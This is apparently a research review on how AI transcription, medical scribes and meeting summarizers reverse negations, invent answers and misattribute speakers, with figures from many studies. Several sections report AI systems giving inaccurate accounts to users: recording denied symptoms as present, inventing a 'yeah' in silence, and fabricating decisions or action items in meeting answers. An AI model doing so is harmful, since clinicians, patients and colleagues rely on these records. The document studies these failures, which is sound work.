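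However, random variation is a poor explanation for the doubling of unsafe notes, because it should improve about as many notes as it spoils. The assumption most favorable to chance is that all 37 notes that were unsafe on clean audio became safe, and 74 others became unsafe. If each of those 111 changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 trials. The noise almost certainly made more notes unsafe, even if lost negations were a small part of the harm.

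A transcript can also change a lot while its WER barely rises, which makes the large rise in unsafe notes less surprising. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the mildest noise caused 2.7 new mistakes in the notes for every additional word error. This ratio doesn't show that each wrong word spoiled almost three facts, because it counts only the net increase in word errors. If a clean transcript has 300 errors and the noisy one has 300 different errors, the increase is zero, although the language model has received a very different text. The 0.71-point rise in WER is also a net change, so it doesn't measure how much of the transcript changed.

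The clearest evidence about polarity comes from the loudest ambient noise, at 5 dB. WER was 4.1 points higher than on clean audio, while the number of conversations with a negation mismatch more than doubled, from 52 to 108. A developer who tracked only WER would see a modest decline in quality but would not see that twice as many conversations contained a reversed symptom or finding.

### How far the result carries

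The exact percentages probably don't transfer to real clinics. The actors were in their twenties, whatever the age of the patient they played. Jiang and colleagues describe the collection as a diverse mix of five specialties, but Fareez and colleagues list 214 respiratory cases and only one dermatological case. The noise was added after the recording, so nobody spoke up or repeated an answer, as people do in a noisy room. The experiment also used only one recognizer, Whisper, and one note-writing model, Qwen3-235B, so it can't separate their weaknesses from those of the general approach. Developers have since released stronger language models that might detect contradictions in a transcript, but no model can restore a "don't" if the rest of the conversation contains no hint of it.

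A second paired experiment supports the general finding that noise changes clinical content. *AegisVox* (2026) tests a system for protecting privacy in long medical recordings and measures, among other things, the share of conversations whose chronology remains safe. Room noise at 12 dB lowered this share by 12.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 17.5). Telephone-quality sound and a degraded microphone had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The measure covers when things happened but not whether the patient affirmed or denied them.

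Evidence on commercial products is weaker. In a study led by the Veterans Health Administration and summarized in NEJM Clinician, 11 AI scribes and three human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. One visit had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. Raters who didn't know who wrote each note preferred the human ones, and The Hospitalist reports that the gap was wider for the noisy visit and the masked one. But only one visit had background noise, and it had no quiet version for comparison, so its wider gap may be due to harder subject matter rather than noise.

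### What the conversation can repair

An error in the transcript doesn't always reach the clinical note. Latif, Faisal and colleagues planted errors directly in transcripts instead of working from audio, so they knew exactly what had changed (*Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, 2026). The note-writing models recovered from 38.6% of the errors because the conversation contained the same information elsewhere. Flipped negations and medical terms replaced by similar-sounding ones were more likely to reach the note when the conversation didn't repeat the information.

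This may partly explain why negation mismatches and unsafe notes didn't rise together in the stress test. If the doctor answers, "Good, no rash then," the transcript still contains one correct denial even when the patient's "don't" is lost. The model may use the wrong one of the two conflicting lines, but it could still get the note right. If a patient mentions in passing that she has stopped taking a drug and the doctor doesn't reply, the transcript contains nothing to correct a mistake.

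Dictation offers less repetition than conversation. A radiologist may dictate "no fracture" only once, and if the recognizer drops the first word, the report lists "fracture" as a finding. Solid figures on this error are hard to find. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical speech recognition, lists left-right confusions and wrong descriptive words as the most common mistakes in radiology. Confusing left and right can be just as dangerous, but it isn't a polarity inversion.

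The largest count covers semantic errors of every kind. Of the 571,264 reports that radiologists finalized before they had *RadCLARE*, a program that detects such errors, 4.19% contained one. Among 873,030 reports written with the program, the rate was 0.85%. The 4.19% is a rough upper limit on the rate of dropped negations in the earlier reports, and the true rate could be far lower. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, a study of German reports, observes that without such software, detection depends entirely on proofreading. To catch a false "fracture", the radiologist has to remember the image or look at it again.

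### Answers that nobody gave

A recognizer can also reverse an answer by adding words. Whisper tends to produce text when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli ran Whisper-large-v3 on 42 clips containing only faint room noise, and it produced words for 61.9% of them. When the audio contains little information, the recognizer's output depends mainly on which wording is probable, so the text is still fluent.

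Most invented text, such as a "thank you for watching" in the middle of a doctor's visit, doesn't reverse what anyone said. But *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the inventions are often repeated acknowledgments, which could do more harm. If a doctor asks, "Are you allergic to penicillin?" and the patient silently shakes her head, the recording contains only the question and a pause. A "yeah" invented in that pause would turn her no into a yes. The experiments count invented words without checking whether they reverse an answer, so they don't establish how often this happens.

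Long pauses raise the risk that a speech recognizer will invent text. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and the rate was higher for speakers who paused longer, as people with aphasia often do.

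Attempts to remove invented words can also remove real ones. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found that Whisper often invents the same phrases, and they lowered WER by deleting a list of these from finished transcripts. But if such a list included "yeah" or "okay", it could also delete a patient's real answer. Training a recognizer to stay quiet can likewise make it miss speech. Of the Whisper versions Zolkepli first tested, one adapted for Malay wrote words on the fewest silent clips, 16.7%, but it recovered only 41.1% of phrases spoken by people or synthetic voices, compared with 69.8% for Whisper-large-v3. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both silence and the same stock phrases spoken aloud. The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases.

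### Newer speech models

Whisper-large-v3 is no longer the most accurate open recognizer. Nvidia's Canary-1B-v2 has a reported average WER of 8.1% on 25 European languages, compared with 9.9% for Whisper. But Zolkepli counts about 4.6 million downloads of Whisper-large-v3 a month, eight times as many as the next most downloaded open model, so its weaknesses still affect many products. The 1.8-point difference in WER is also weak evidence of how well the models handle negations, since the stress test found almost the same WER at 15 and 10 dB of ambient noise but 16 more conversations with a mismatch.

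Some newer systems write medical notes directly from recordings, without a transcript. In *JYVA at BeTraC*, Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model that accepts audio, to do this. They report signs of fewer hallucinations and more stable results on difficult audio. The system scored 0.50 out of 1 on a measure of how well its notes capture the medical concepts in a visit, placing fourth among the lightweight entries in a competition. That score doesn't measure how many denied symptoms the notes recorded as present. Skipping the transcript removes one place where a "don't" can disappear, but a doctor who doubts a line in the note would have to go back to the recording.

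## Clinical notes checked sentence by sentence

In the noise experiments, a language model graded the notes. Doctors can read the notes instead, which is slower and costs more, but they can judge whether an error could harm the patient. Asgari and colleagues organized the largest check of this kind and are among the few who counted reversed statements separately.

### Fifty doctors and 12,999 sentences

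Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each. Nearly all the consultations came from PriMock57, a public collection of British primary-care visits in which clinicians see actors playing patients. GPT-4-32k-0613, a version of GPT-4 from 2023, wrote the notes from existing transcripts, and the prompt or the procedure changed between experiments. The experiments produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences.

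Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note. They marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and searched the transcript for relevant statements missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The software showed the closest-matching transcript sentences beside each sentence of the note. This should help them catch reversals, because the closest match to "has chest pain" may well be the line where the patient denied it. But the doctors were paid £5 per note and had to read about 140 sentences for each, so they probably missed some errors.

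They found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47%. Of these, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations, 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated. The rate of negation errors was therefore

56 / 12,999 = 0.43% of sentences.

The average note had 29 sentences, so the rate per note is much higher than the rate per sentence. If every negation error was in a different note, 56 of the 450 notes, or about one in eight, contained one. If some notes had several, fewer notes were affected.

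These 56 errors may not include every inversion, because Asgari and colleagues define a negation error as output that "negates a clinically relevant fact". Writing "no chest pain" when the patient complained of it clearly fits that definition. Recording chest pain that the patient denied fits less well, and the doctors may have labelled some errors of that sort as fabrications.

The doctors rated 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or management. That figure covers all four types of hallucination, not negations alone. Asgari and colleagues single out negations as the most concerning type. Most negations were in the plan, where a colleague may act on them, and a reader who wasn't at the visit can't easily tell which of two conflicting statements is true. Omissions were less likely to be major (17%) but much more common, so the doctors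 found 286 major omissions, more than three for every major hallucination.

The 0.43% rate is an average across 18 very different set-ups, so it doesn't describe any single system. One set-up produced 54 hallucinations, over a quarter of the total. Another started from deliberately bad notes to test whether the model could repair them in a second pass. In a third, clinicians wrote the notes, and that batch must be included for 18 batches of 25 to make 450. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI and took their starting prompts from the company's product, although they declared no competing interests.

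### What the prompts changed

Asgari and colleagues used the counts to improve their prompts. In Experiment 3, they told GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death", gave it a template to fill in, and asked for very short notes. In Experiment 8, they dropped the warning, used a different template, let the model mark the status of a problem as "unknown", and added a list of style rules. One rule was to "include ALL important negations in the relevant sections", with "the patient has no fever" as an example. Another was to record whether the patient had any drug allergies.

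In Experiment 5, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. The results for 25 notes each were:

| | Experiment 3 | Experiment 8 (new rules) | Experiment 5 (facts first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

The fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be due to chance. If each of the five errors were equally likely to occur in either experiment, a split at least this uneven would happen 37.5% of the time. The same calculation for major omissions gives about 2%, so that improvement is probably real.

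The effect of the rule about negations is harder to isolate because so much else changed with it. A model told to be brief may leave out a patient's denial, and the rule should prevent that. But the rule doesn't help the model determine whether the patient said yes or no, and a note with more denials has more places for a false one. The comparison also counts all hallucinations together, so it doesn't show whether reversals became rarer.

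A separate series of experiments, in which GPT-4 filled in a fixed data structure, had a similar result. The first prompt had no style rules, and later ones added the rule about negations along with many others. Major omissions fell from 61 to none and minor ones from 130 to 54, but hallucinations fell only from four to three. The new rules apparently made the notes more complete but had little effect on the number of false statements.

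The poor result for extracting facts first is surprising, since a list of facts seems like it should keep a model close to its source. Minor hallucinations also rose, from 5 to 29. Asgari and colleagues dropped the method without testing why it failed. One likely reason is that a list separates answers from their questions. Suppose the doctor asks, "Any chest pain when you're resting?" and the patient says no. If the list says "No chest pain", it no longer shows that the denial applied only to rest. Anything missing from the list will also be missing from the note, which would explain the rise in omissions. Experiment 3 also had a newer prompt structure, which may account for part of the gap, but fact extraction did worse than the company's original prompt too.

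### An audit of three commercial scribes

Commercial scribes have changed a great deal since 2023. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three of them, which they don't name. Most of the notes date from August 2026. The scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations, including all 57 in PriMock57. Two of the products listened to audio, and the third received transcripts. Language models did most of the checking:

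1. Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pass on.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript, under instructions to refute it if they defensibly could.
3. When the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

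After this, 618 findings remained, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) had at least one. Many findings describe the same mistake, and Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors. The products also had no patient records, which might have prevented some invented names, sexes and dates. If those are excluded, 24.8% of the notes had at least one finding.

One of the twelve searches looked for flipped polarity. It produced 167 candidates, of which 24 were confirmed, so at most 4.2% of notes had a confirmed flip. The search for statements attributed to the wrong person or source produced 28 confirmed cases. In one consultation, the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note said the patient denied both. Sixteen findings were of this kind, and they came from only four consultations.

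Other searches also found reversals. A clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately retracted it, saying "not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note read "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues don't class this as a negation error because, in their view, the scribe mistook a retracted remark for the final decision. It is still a polarity inversion, since the note records a treatment the clinician had just ruled out.

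Some errors can't be classified. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. If the patient said no, the note reversed the answer. In any case, a doctor who relied on the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

The audit's most useful test measured how much the error count depends on the checking instructions. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, this time keeping any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. It had confirmed 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction, and it confirmed 79.0% under this lenient one. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

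Doctors' judgments were closer to the lenient standard. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also accepted all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in unlabeled. Either the strict review throws out many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

The count of flips is just as sensitive to the standard. The strict review confirmed 24 of the 167 candidate flips, or 4 per 100 notes. The lenient review confirmed between 63% and 94% of candidates in every category with enough of them to measure. At those rates, it would confirm 105 to 157 flips, or 19 to 28 per 100 notes. Doctors in the experiments by Asgari and colleagues found 12 negation errors per 100 notes, which falls between the strict and lenient figures. So these figures can't show whether scribes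 in 2026 reverse fewer statements than GPT-4 did in 2023, even though the two studies share many of the same consultations.

Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output and so could benefit from evidence that scribes need checking. They published their prompts and all 618 findings, so others can repeat the audit under a different standard.

### Pilots, a purchasing test and stroke reports

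Other checks of AI-written clinical text report many errors but have no category for reversals. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) describes a test of two commercial scribes. The researchers turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, and medical residents read the doctor's part aloud to the scribes. The residents then checked the draft notes and found 127 errors, most of them omissions. Only ten were "wrong outputs", the class where most reversals would belong, along with mistakes such as naming the wrong test.

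Taylor, Jost and colleagues, in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Physicians rated 356 drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours later and from memory. Several of the published examples are reversals or come close:

- One note said to increase a dose if symptoms improved, contrary to the treatment plan.
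- Another said the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, which was wrong. The physician gave this error the highest severity rating.
- A third listed an anxiety drug for the patient that was really the spouse's.

The survey had categories for omissions, hallucinations, accidental inclusions and bias but not for reversals, so the number of reversals is unknown. Of the 356 notes, 19 (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected.

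TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* gives another example, from the physician Rebecca Andrews. Her patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the AI scribe interpreted this as meaning the patient was a vegetarian. "More" implies that the patient already ate some meat, so the scribe got the facts backwards.

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), reviewed how the province had approved 20 AI scribes for purchase by healthcare providers. Every vendor had submitted notes on the same two simulated visits, and medical evaluators found inaccuracies in the notes of all 20. Some notes stated that there were "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. This is a fabrication rather than an inversion, but a later reader would take it for an examination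 result.

Accuracy made up only 4% of the vendors' score, and a product could get zero for it and still win approval. The vendors produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them, but they could have run a recording several times and sent in the best result. If so, the error counts may be too low.

In the study of stroke reports, *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, radiologists examined 100 summaries from each of four small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The clearest reversal involved a patient who had a hemorrhage during the procedure, which stopped by itself. All four models omitted the hemorrhage and stated that there had been no complication. The researchers had trained the models on 1,900 earlier reports. If most of those procedures went smoothly, "no complications" would be the expected wording,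 and errors would cluster where the expected wording is false, as they did in the tests with short questions. The most common hallucination, with 51 cases, was naming the wrong side of the body rather than a reversal.

The headline figures from these sources use different units:

| Source | Main result | Separate count of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences | 56 negation errors |
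| Fox and colleagues | Confirmed errors in 31.3% of notes | 24 flips from one search |
| Biro | Errors in 70% of 44 notes | None |
| Taylor and colleagues | Omissions in 18% of notes, hallucinations in 11.5% | None |
| Office of the Auditor General of Ontario | Fabrications from 9 of 20 vendors, wrong drug from 12 | None |
| *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* | Hallucinations in 23–25% of summaries | None |

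Ranking these rates would be a mistake because they count errors differently. In Ontario, a vendor with one fabrication in two notes counts the same as a vendor with ten. The 70% in Biro's test includes every omission a resident thought worth flagging, while Fox and colleagues rejected most proposed omissions as unimportant or debatable. Even in the two studies that count reversals, one number comes from doctors labelling sentences and the other from models assigned to refute each other's findings.

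### Errors in notes that people write

Doctors' own notes contain errors too, which is a common reply to such figures. Asgari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Moramarco and others that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. They argue that their best prompts did better, with one or two major hallucinations and at most ten major omissions in 25 notes.

That compares the model's major errors with errors of every size, which favors the model. The claim still holds when minor errors are included, at least for Experiment 11, the last in the series with a fixed data structure, whose notes averaged 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions. But this was one of the two best results out of 18, and the researchers had refined the prompts on the same consultations they used for scoring. Moramarco's reviewers also applied their own standard, and the audit of the three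 scribes shows how much the choice of standard can matter.

It is better to have the same people judge both clinician-written and AI-generated notes. In Experiment 17, clinicians at the company wrote notes from the transcripts, and reviewers labelled them in the usual way. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for hallucinations. The study compared notes by the AI scribe Suki with notes that physicians wrote from the same recordings of 97 real visits in October 2024. Two reviewers, who didn't know which was which, rated each note. They reported hallucinations in 31% of Suki's notes and 20% of the physicians', but they preferred Suki's note more often (47% against 39%), perhaps partly because they found its notes more thorough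 and better organized. Most of the researchers worked for Suki, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its errors.

When the Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with human note-takers, thoroughness and organization were among the scribes' weakest points, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The study measured quality on a rating scale and didn't count errors.

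Human notes are far from perfect, and the evidence is mixed on whether they contain more false statements than AI notes. None of these figures separates reversals from other errors, so they can't show whether an AI scribe is more likely than a doctor to turn a no into a yes. The human notes in these comparisons are also unusual because the writers worked from a recording or a transcript. A doctor in a clinic writes partly from memory and may forget what the patient denied, but can also see nonverbal answers, such as a shake of the head.

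A scribe's draft isn't supposed to be the final note, either. These studies compare drafts, but the comparison that matters for patients is between the notes doctors sign with a scribe's help and those they sign without one. How much review improves a draft will depend partly on how closely the doctor reads it. In the Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 143 of them unchanged. Some of those drafts may not have needed changes.

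## Meeting summaries: wrong speakers and decisions never made

A doctor and a patient say such different things that a reader can often tell them apart without speaker labels. In a meeting, any of five colleagues might have said a given sentence, so the reader depends much more on the labels. People also read meeting summaries largely to find out who took which position and what the group agreed.

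### Two routes to the wrong speaker

Suppose Omar wants to launch an app on March 3, and Nadia says, "I'm against that until we've finished the security test." The summary reads, "Nadia proposed launching on March 3. Omar objected because the security test wasn't finished." The proposal, the date and the reason are correct, but the speakers are swapped. A manager who missed the meeting will think Nadia was ready to skip the test, and if the launch goes wrong, she may get the blame for a plan she opposed.

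The names could have been swapped at either of two stages. Diarization may have put Nadia's label on Omar's words and Omar's on hers, in which case the language model accurately summarized a mislabeled transcript. Or the labels may have been right, and the language model swapped the names as it wrote. Both errors produce the same sentence, but comparing the summary with the transcript exposes only the language model's mistake.

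Diarization software may also attach one person's short remark to another person's longer one, as *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If Nadia's objection is added to the end of Omar's turn, the transcript shows Omar proposing a date and then opposing it. A summarizer might write that Omar changed his mind and leave out Nadia's objection.

In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested how well software keeps track of who said what in 129 office meetings with three to seven speakers each. They compared five commercial services, including OpenAI, Deepgram and AssemblyAI, with two open systems and one from their own company, Foyer. Their main measure counts missing, wrong and extra words under each speaker's label, and each person has to keep the same label from one meeting to the next. Foyer's system did best,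 averaging about 47 errors per 100 words across the original recordings, a version with added noise, and recordings of dinner parties, while the next best averaged about 55. These figures combine misheard words with misattributed ones, so they don't show how often only the speaker was wrong.

People talk over each other in about 30% of the speech in the office meetings. In the output that Vispute and colleagues used, four of the five commercial services assigned each word or segment to a single speaker and didn't show when two people spoke at once. An objection that interrupts a proposal is therefore probably among the harder remarks to label correctly, although the researchers didn't separate objections from other speech.

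### Summaries of scrambled transcripts

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two transcription competitions, reports an experiment that measured how wrong speaker labels affect summaries, using the same collection of office meetings. The researchers gave every utterance in the correct transcripts a random speaker label. In a second version they deleted each word with a probability of 50%, and in a third they did both. They instructed Gemini 2.0 Flash to write eight summaries of about 200 words from each transcript and to make clear who said what. GPT-4o then compared the summaries with the original transcript and scored their consistency, relevance, coherence and fluency.

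Deleting half the words lowered the scores appreciably, with or without random speaker labels. Random labels alone did not, even though they gave at least 57% of the words the wrong speaker. That minimum is half of the 114% these transcripts scored on a version of word error rate that also counts speaker errors. A misattributed word adds at most two errors, because it is missing from one speaker and extra for another.

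The review, which also covers summaries of the competitors' transcripts, concludes that language models are remarkably good at recovering from transcription errors. Recovery probably doesn't explain the result with random labels, because little in such a transcript shows whether speaker 2 or speaker 4 made a proposal, and Gemini could seldom have restored the right label. Either its summaries named the wrong people and GPT-4o failed to penalize this, or Gemini disregarded its instructions and left most speakers out. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations because none of them covers attribution alone.

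Fluency scores hardly changed in any version, and the researchers thought all the summaries they inspected were well written. A summary that attributes opinions to random speakers can apparently read as smoothly as a correct one. In preliminary tests without the instruction to attribute statements, the summaries were too generic for any score to track transcription errors. Leaving out names prevents misattribution, but then the manager can't learn from the summary that Nadia objected.

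### Wrong names from correct labels

Speakers say "I", "you" and "that", and a summary has to replace these words with names and descriptions. If Nadia objects to a proposal, the model must connect her "I" to the label on her turn and her "that" to the proposal, which Omar may have made several turns earlier. *M3-SLU* (2025), a test of how well models follow conversations among several speakers, found that the models were better at understanding what people said than at identifying who said it. Even with correct transcripts, the models failed to tell speakers apart accurately.

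A meeting's style seems to affect how accurately some models refer to its participants. In *What's under the hood*, Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) had graduate students annotate summaries of 35 meetings. Summaries by GPT-3.5 and Zephyr-7B had more wrong or missing references to participants when the meeting was full of informal speech or its important points were thinly scattered. The study found no such link for three older kinds of model.

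Ramnath and colleagues looked for misattribution in written chats, which need no diarization. Their scheme, DIAL-SUMMER, sorts errors into two levels. Five types concern the dialogue as a whole: misattributed speakers, turns in the wrong order, missing turns, assumptions about a speaker's identity (such as gender), and speakers' statements presented as established fact. The other five concern the content of a turn, including changed meaning, wrongly linked details and invented statements.

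Researchers had Llama 3.3 70B summarize 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Two professional annotators checked each summary for every type of error and marked the sentences responsible, and the researchers settled disagreements. Most types of unsupported content appeared in about 15–30% of summaries. Misattributed speakers and reordered turns together affected 24%, so misattribution alone affected at most 24%. It usually occurred in the middle of a summary and typically involved a single sentence.

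Even a rate somewhat below 24% would be high for conversations between only two participants, named "Human" and "Assistant". Meetings give a model more people to confuse. But a misattribution in such a chat may not reverse anyone's position, and Ramnath and colleagues didn't count reversals separately. Llama 3.3 70B is also well behind the strongest current models.

They also gave four language models a definition and a few examples and asked them to find the errors. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries a model flags and the share of sound summaries it passes. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure.

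| Judge | Speaker misattribution | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 58.7% | 47.8% |

A score near 71% may mean that a judge misses many errors. For example, if GPT-5 passed 95% of the summaries without a misattribution, it would have found only 47% of those with one. The scores for changed meaning, the category that would contain most other reversals, are close to what guessing would produce. They may be low partly because the annotators were strict and marked changes that the judges treated as harmless.

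An older study, *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024), had better results. It used GPT-4o to check meeting summaries from QMSum Mistake, a collection that the same researchers had annotated for *What's Wrong?* (2024). GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 85.3% on coreference errors, which include statements attributed to the wrong person. It rose to 89.0% when GPT-4o listed possible errors and then rated their severity before giving a score. The summaries came from models such as GPT-3.5 and Pegasus-X, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot.

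### A search for questions that fail

The largest study of errors about meetings tests answers to questions rather than summaries. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, gave models a transcript and asked about it, as a user of a meeting assistant might. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such an assistant, but they tested the underlying OpenAI models rather than a finished product. A fixed list of questions might miss the kinds an assistant finds hardest, so they built a system that learns where it fails and asks more questions of that kind. Each round works as follows:

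1. A planner studies the results so far, without seeing the transcript, and chooses ten strategies. Each names a kind of reasoning to test, such as recalling who said something or listing every item in a discussion.
2. A generator reads the transcript and turns each strategy into a question that a participant might naturally ask.
3. A filter rejects questions that the transcript can't answer, that ask for opinions, or that sound like an exam. The system also drops near-duplicates.
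4. The assistant answers the remaining questions.
5. A grader called MARC scores each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness. It sees only the transcript, the question and the answer, so it doesn't know what weakness the planner was looking for.
6. The scores go back to the planner.

After 20 rounds, the system has asked up to 200 questions about a transcript. GPT-5.2 does every job except the assistant's.

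The planner has to divide its questions between kinds of reasoning that have already produced failures and kinds it has hardly tried. To help it, the system gives each kind a priority of

r + √(ln N / k),

where r is the rate of failures so far (a near miss counts as half), N is the total number of questions asked, and k is the number that tested this kind of reasoning. Suppose the system has asked 100 questions. Twenty tested recall of speakers, with a failure rate of 0.15, so the priority is 0.15 + 0.48 = 0.63. Only two tested the order of events, and the assistant answered both correctly, which gives 0 + 1.52 = 1.52. The planner therefore has reason to test the order of events further before concluding that the assistant handles it well.

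The 20 transcripts came from QMSum, a public collection. Six were product design meetings with four people in assigned roles, six were research group meetings, and eight were parliamentary sessions with 7 to 105 speakers. An answer counts as a failure if it scores 3 or lower on either scale, so a truthful answer that leaves out something important also fails.

GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. All three did worst on design meetings and best on parliamentary sessions. GPT-5.2-chat, for example, failed on 7.0% of questions about design meetings and 3.4% of those about parliamentary sessions. This is consistent with the link between informal speech and wrong references in the older summaries, since parliamentary speakers take formal turns while designers change the subject quickly. But GPT-5.2-chat's failures were more often severe (a score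 of 1 or 2) on parliamentary sessions, at 41%, than on design meetings, at 22%.

### Decisions and tasks nobody agreed to

A language model sorted the 1,049 failures into eight types. The most common, at 27.3%, was overconfident paraphrase, in which the assistant gives a vague remark one definite meaning. Invented counts or claims of completeness (16.9%) and speaker misattribution (16.0%) came next. MARC compares each answer with the same transcript the assistant read, so these misattributions came from the assistant's language model, not from diarization.

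Overstated decisions made up 13.4% of failures. Suppose a designer says, "Rubber could work, let's see what it costs," and the conversation moves on. A user later asks what the team chose for the case, and the assistant replies that the team decided on rubber. This answer is a polarity inversion if someone had said the choice would have to wait, because it affirms a decision the group had put off. Otherwise, it is closer to a lost qualifier. The category covers both, and Khairy and colleagues don't report how many of the 141 cases contradicted an explicit statement.

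In 10.4% of failures, the assistant invented an action item by turning general discussion into a task with an owner or a deadline. In another 4.0%, it mischaracterized intent, for example by reporting that someone opposed a design because of its cost when they objected to its looks. This isn't an inversion, because the summary still correctly reports that the person opposed the design, but the wrong reason could lead a colleague to solve the wrong problem.

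Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of each type gives an approximate number of errors per 1,000 questions:

| Type of failure | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Overstated decision | 4 | 18 | 19 |
| Invented action item | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Mischaracterized intent | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Misattributions and overstated decisions were much rarer with GPT-5.2-chat than with GPT-4.1, but invented action items were about equally common. This may be because a newer model is more inclined to produce useful output, and a list of tasks looks more useful than a statement that nobody took any on. The numbers are small, with about 28 invented action items for each model.

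### Why these rates don't describe ordinary use

The search is designed to find failures, so its rates should be higher than what a typical user would see. Khairy and colleagues measured part of this effect on five of the transcripts. The failure rate was 7.1% with the full system, 4.5% with all 200 questions written in advance, and 2.9% when the system chose the kinds of reasoning at random. Even 2.9% may overstate the rate in ordinary use, because many people ask only for an overview or a list of topics.

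MeetingProbe, the set of questions and answers that the researchers released, is even less representative. Failures make up 35% of its entries (1,047 failures and 1,962 correct answers). But the three models' failure rates imply that the system asked about 10,000 questions, and the set leaves out most of the correct answers.

The researchers also tested two models from other developers on the 1,047 questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on 48.2% and Llama 3.3 70B on 64.4%, compared with 76.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. This comparison is biased against GPT-4.1-mini, because half the questions were chosen because it had failed on them. All five models failed on 124 of the questions (11.8%), which suggests that some passages are hard for language models in general.

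Failure rates for questions can't be converted into rates for summaries, and it isn't clear which would be higher. An assistant asked "Who objected to the March launch?" has to name someone, while a summarizer can write that there were concerns. But a question also directs the model to the relevant passage, whereas a summarizer has to keep track of every speaker and decision at once. Many summary prompts, including the one in the experiment with scrambled labels, include a request for decisions and action items. This could lead a model to report a decision even if the group made none, but neither study tested that.

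### How reliable is the grader?

Every rate in the study depends on MARC, which consists of GPT-5.2 and a detailed scoring guide. Khairy and colleagues tested it on 90 answers about six other meetings. A third of the answers were good, a third were thin, and a third were good answers the researchers had deliberately damaged. Three Claude Sonnet 4 judges set the expected ratings, which the researchers checked against the transcripts. MARC caught 81% of the answers that should have failed, and 85% of its failing ratings were correct.

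In a second test, GPT-5.2 inserted one factual error into each of 239 answers that MARC had rated as correct. It had to cite a passage of the transcript that contradicted the error, and software confirmed that the passage existed. MARC then failed 219 of the altered answers, or 91.6%:

| Inserted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong order or timing | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Swapped speaker | 93 of 95 (97.9%) |
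| Reversed claim | 55 of 58 (94.8%) |
| Invented detail | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Changed number | 44 of 56 (78.6%) |

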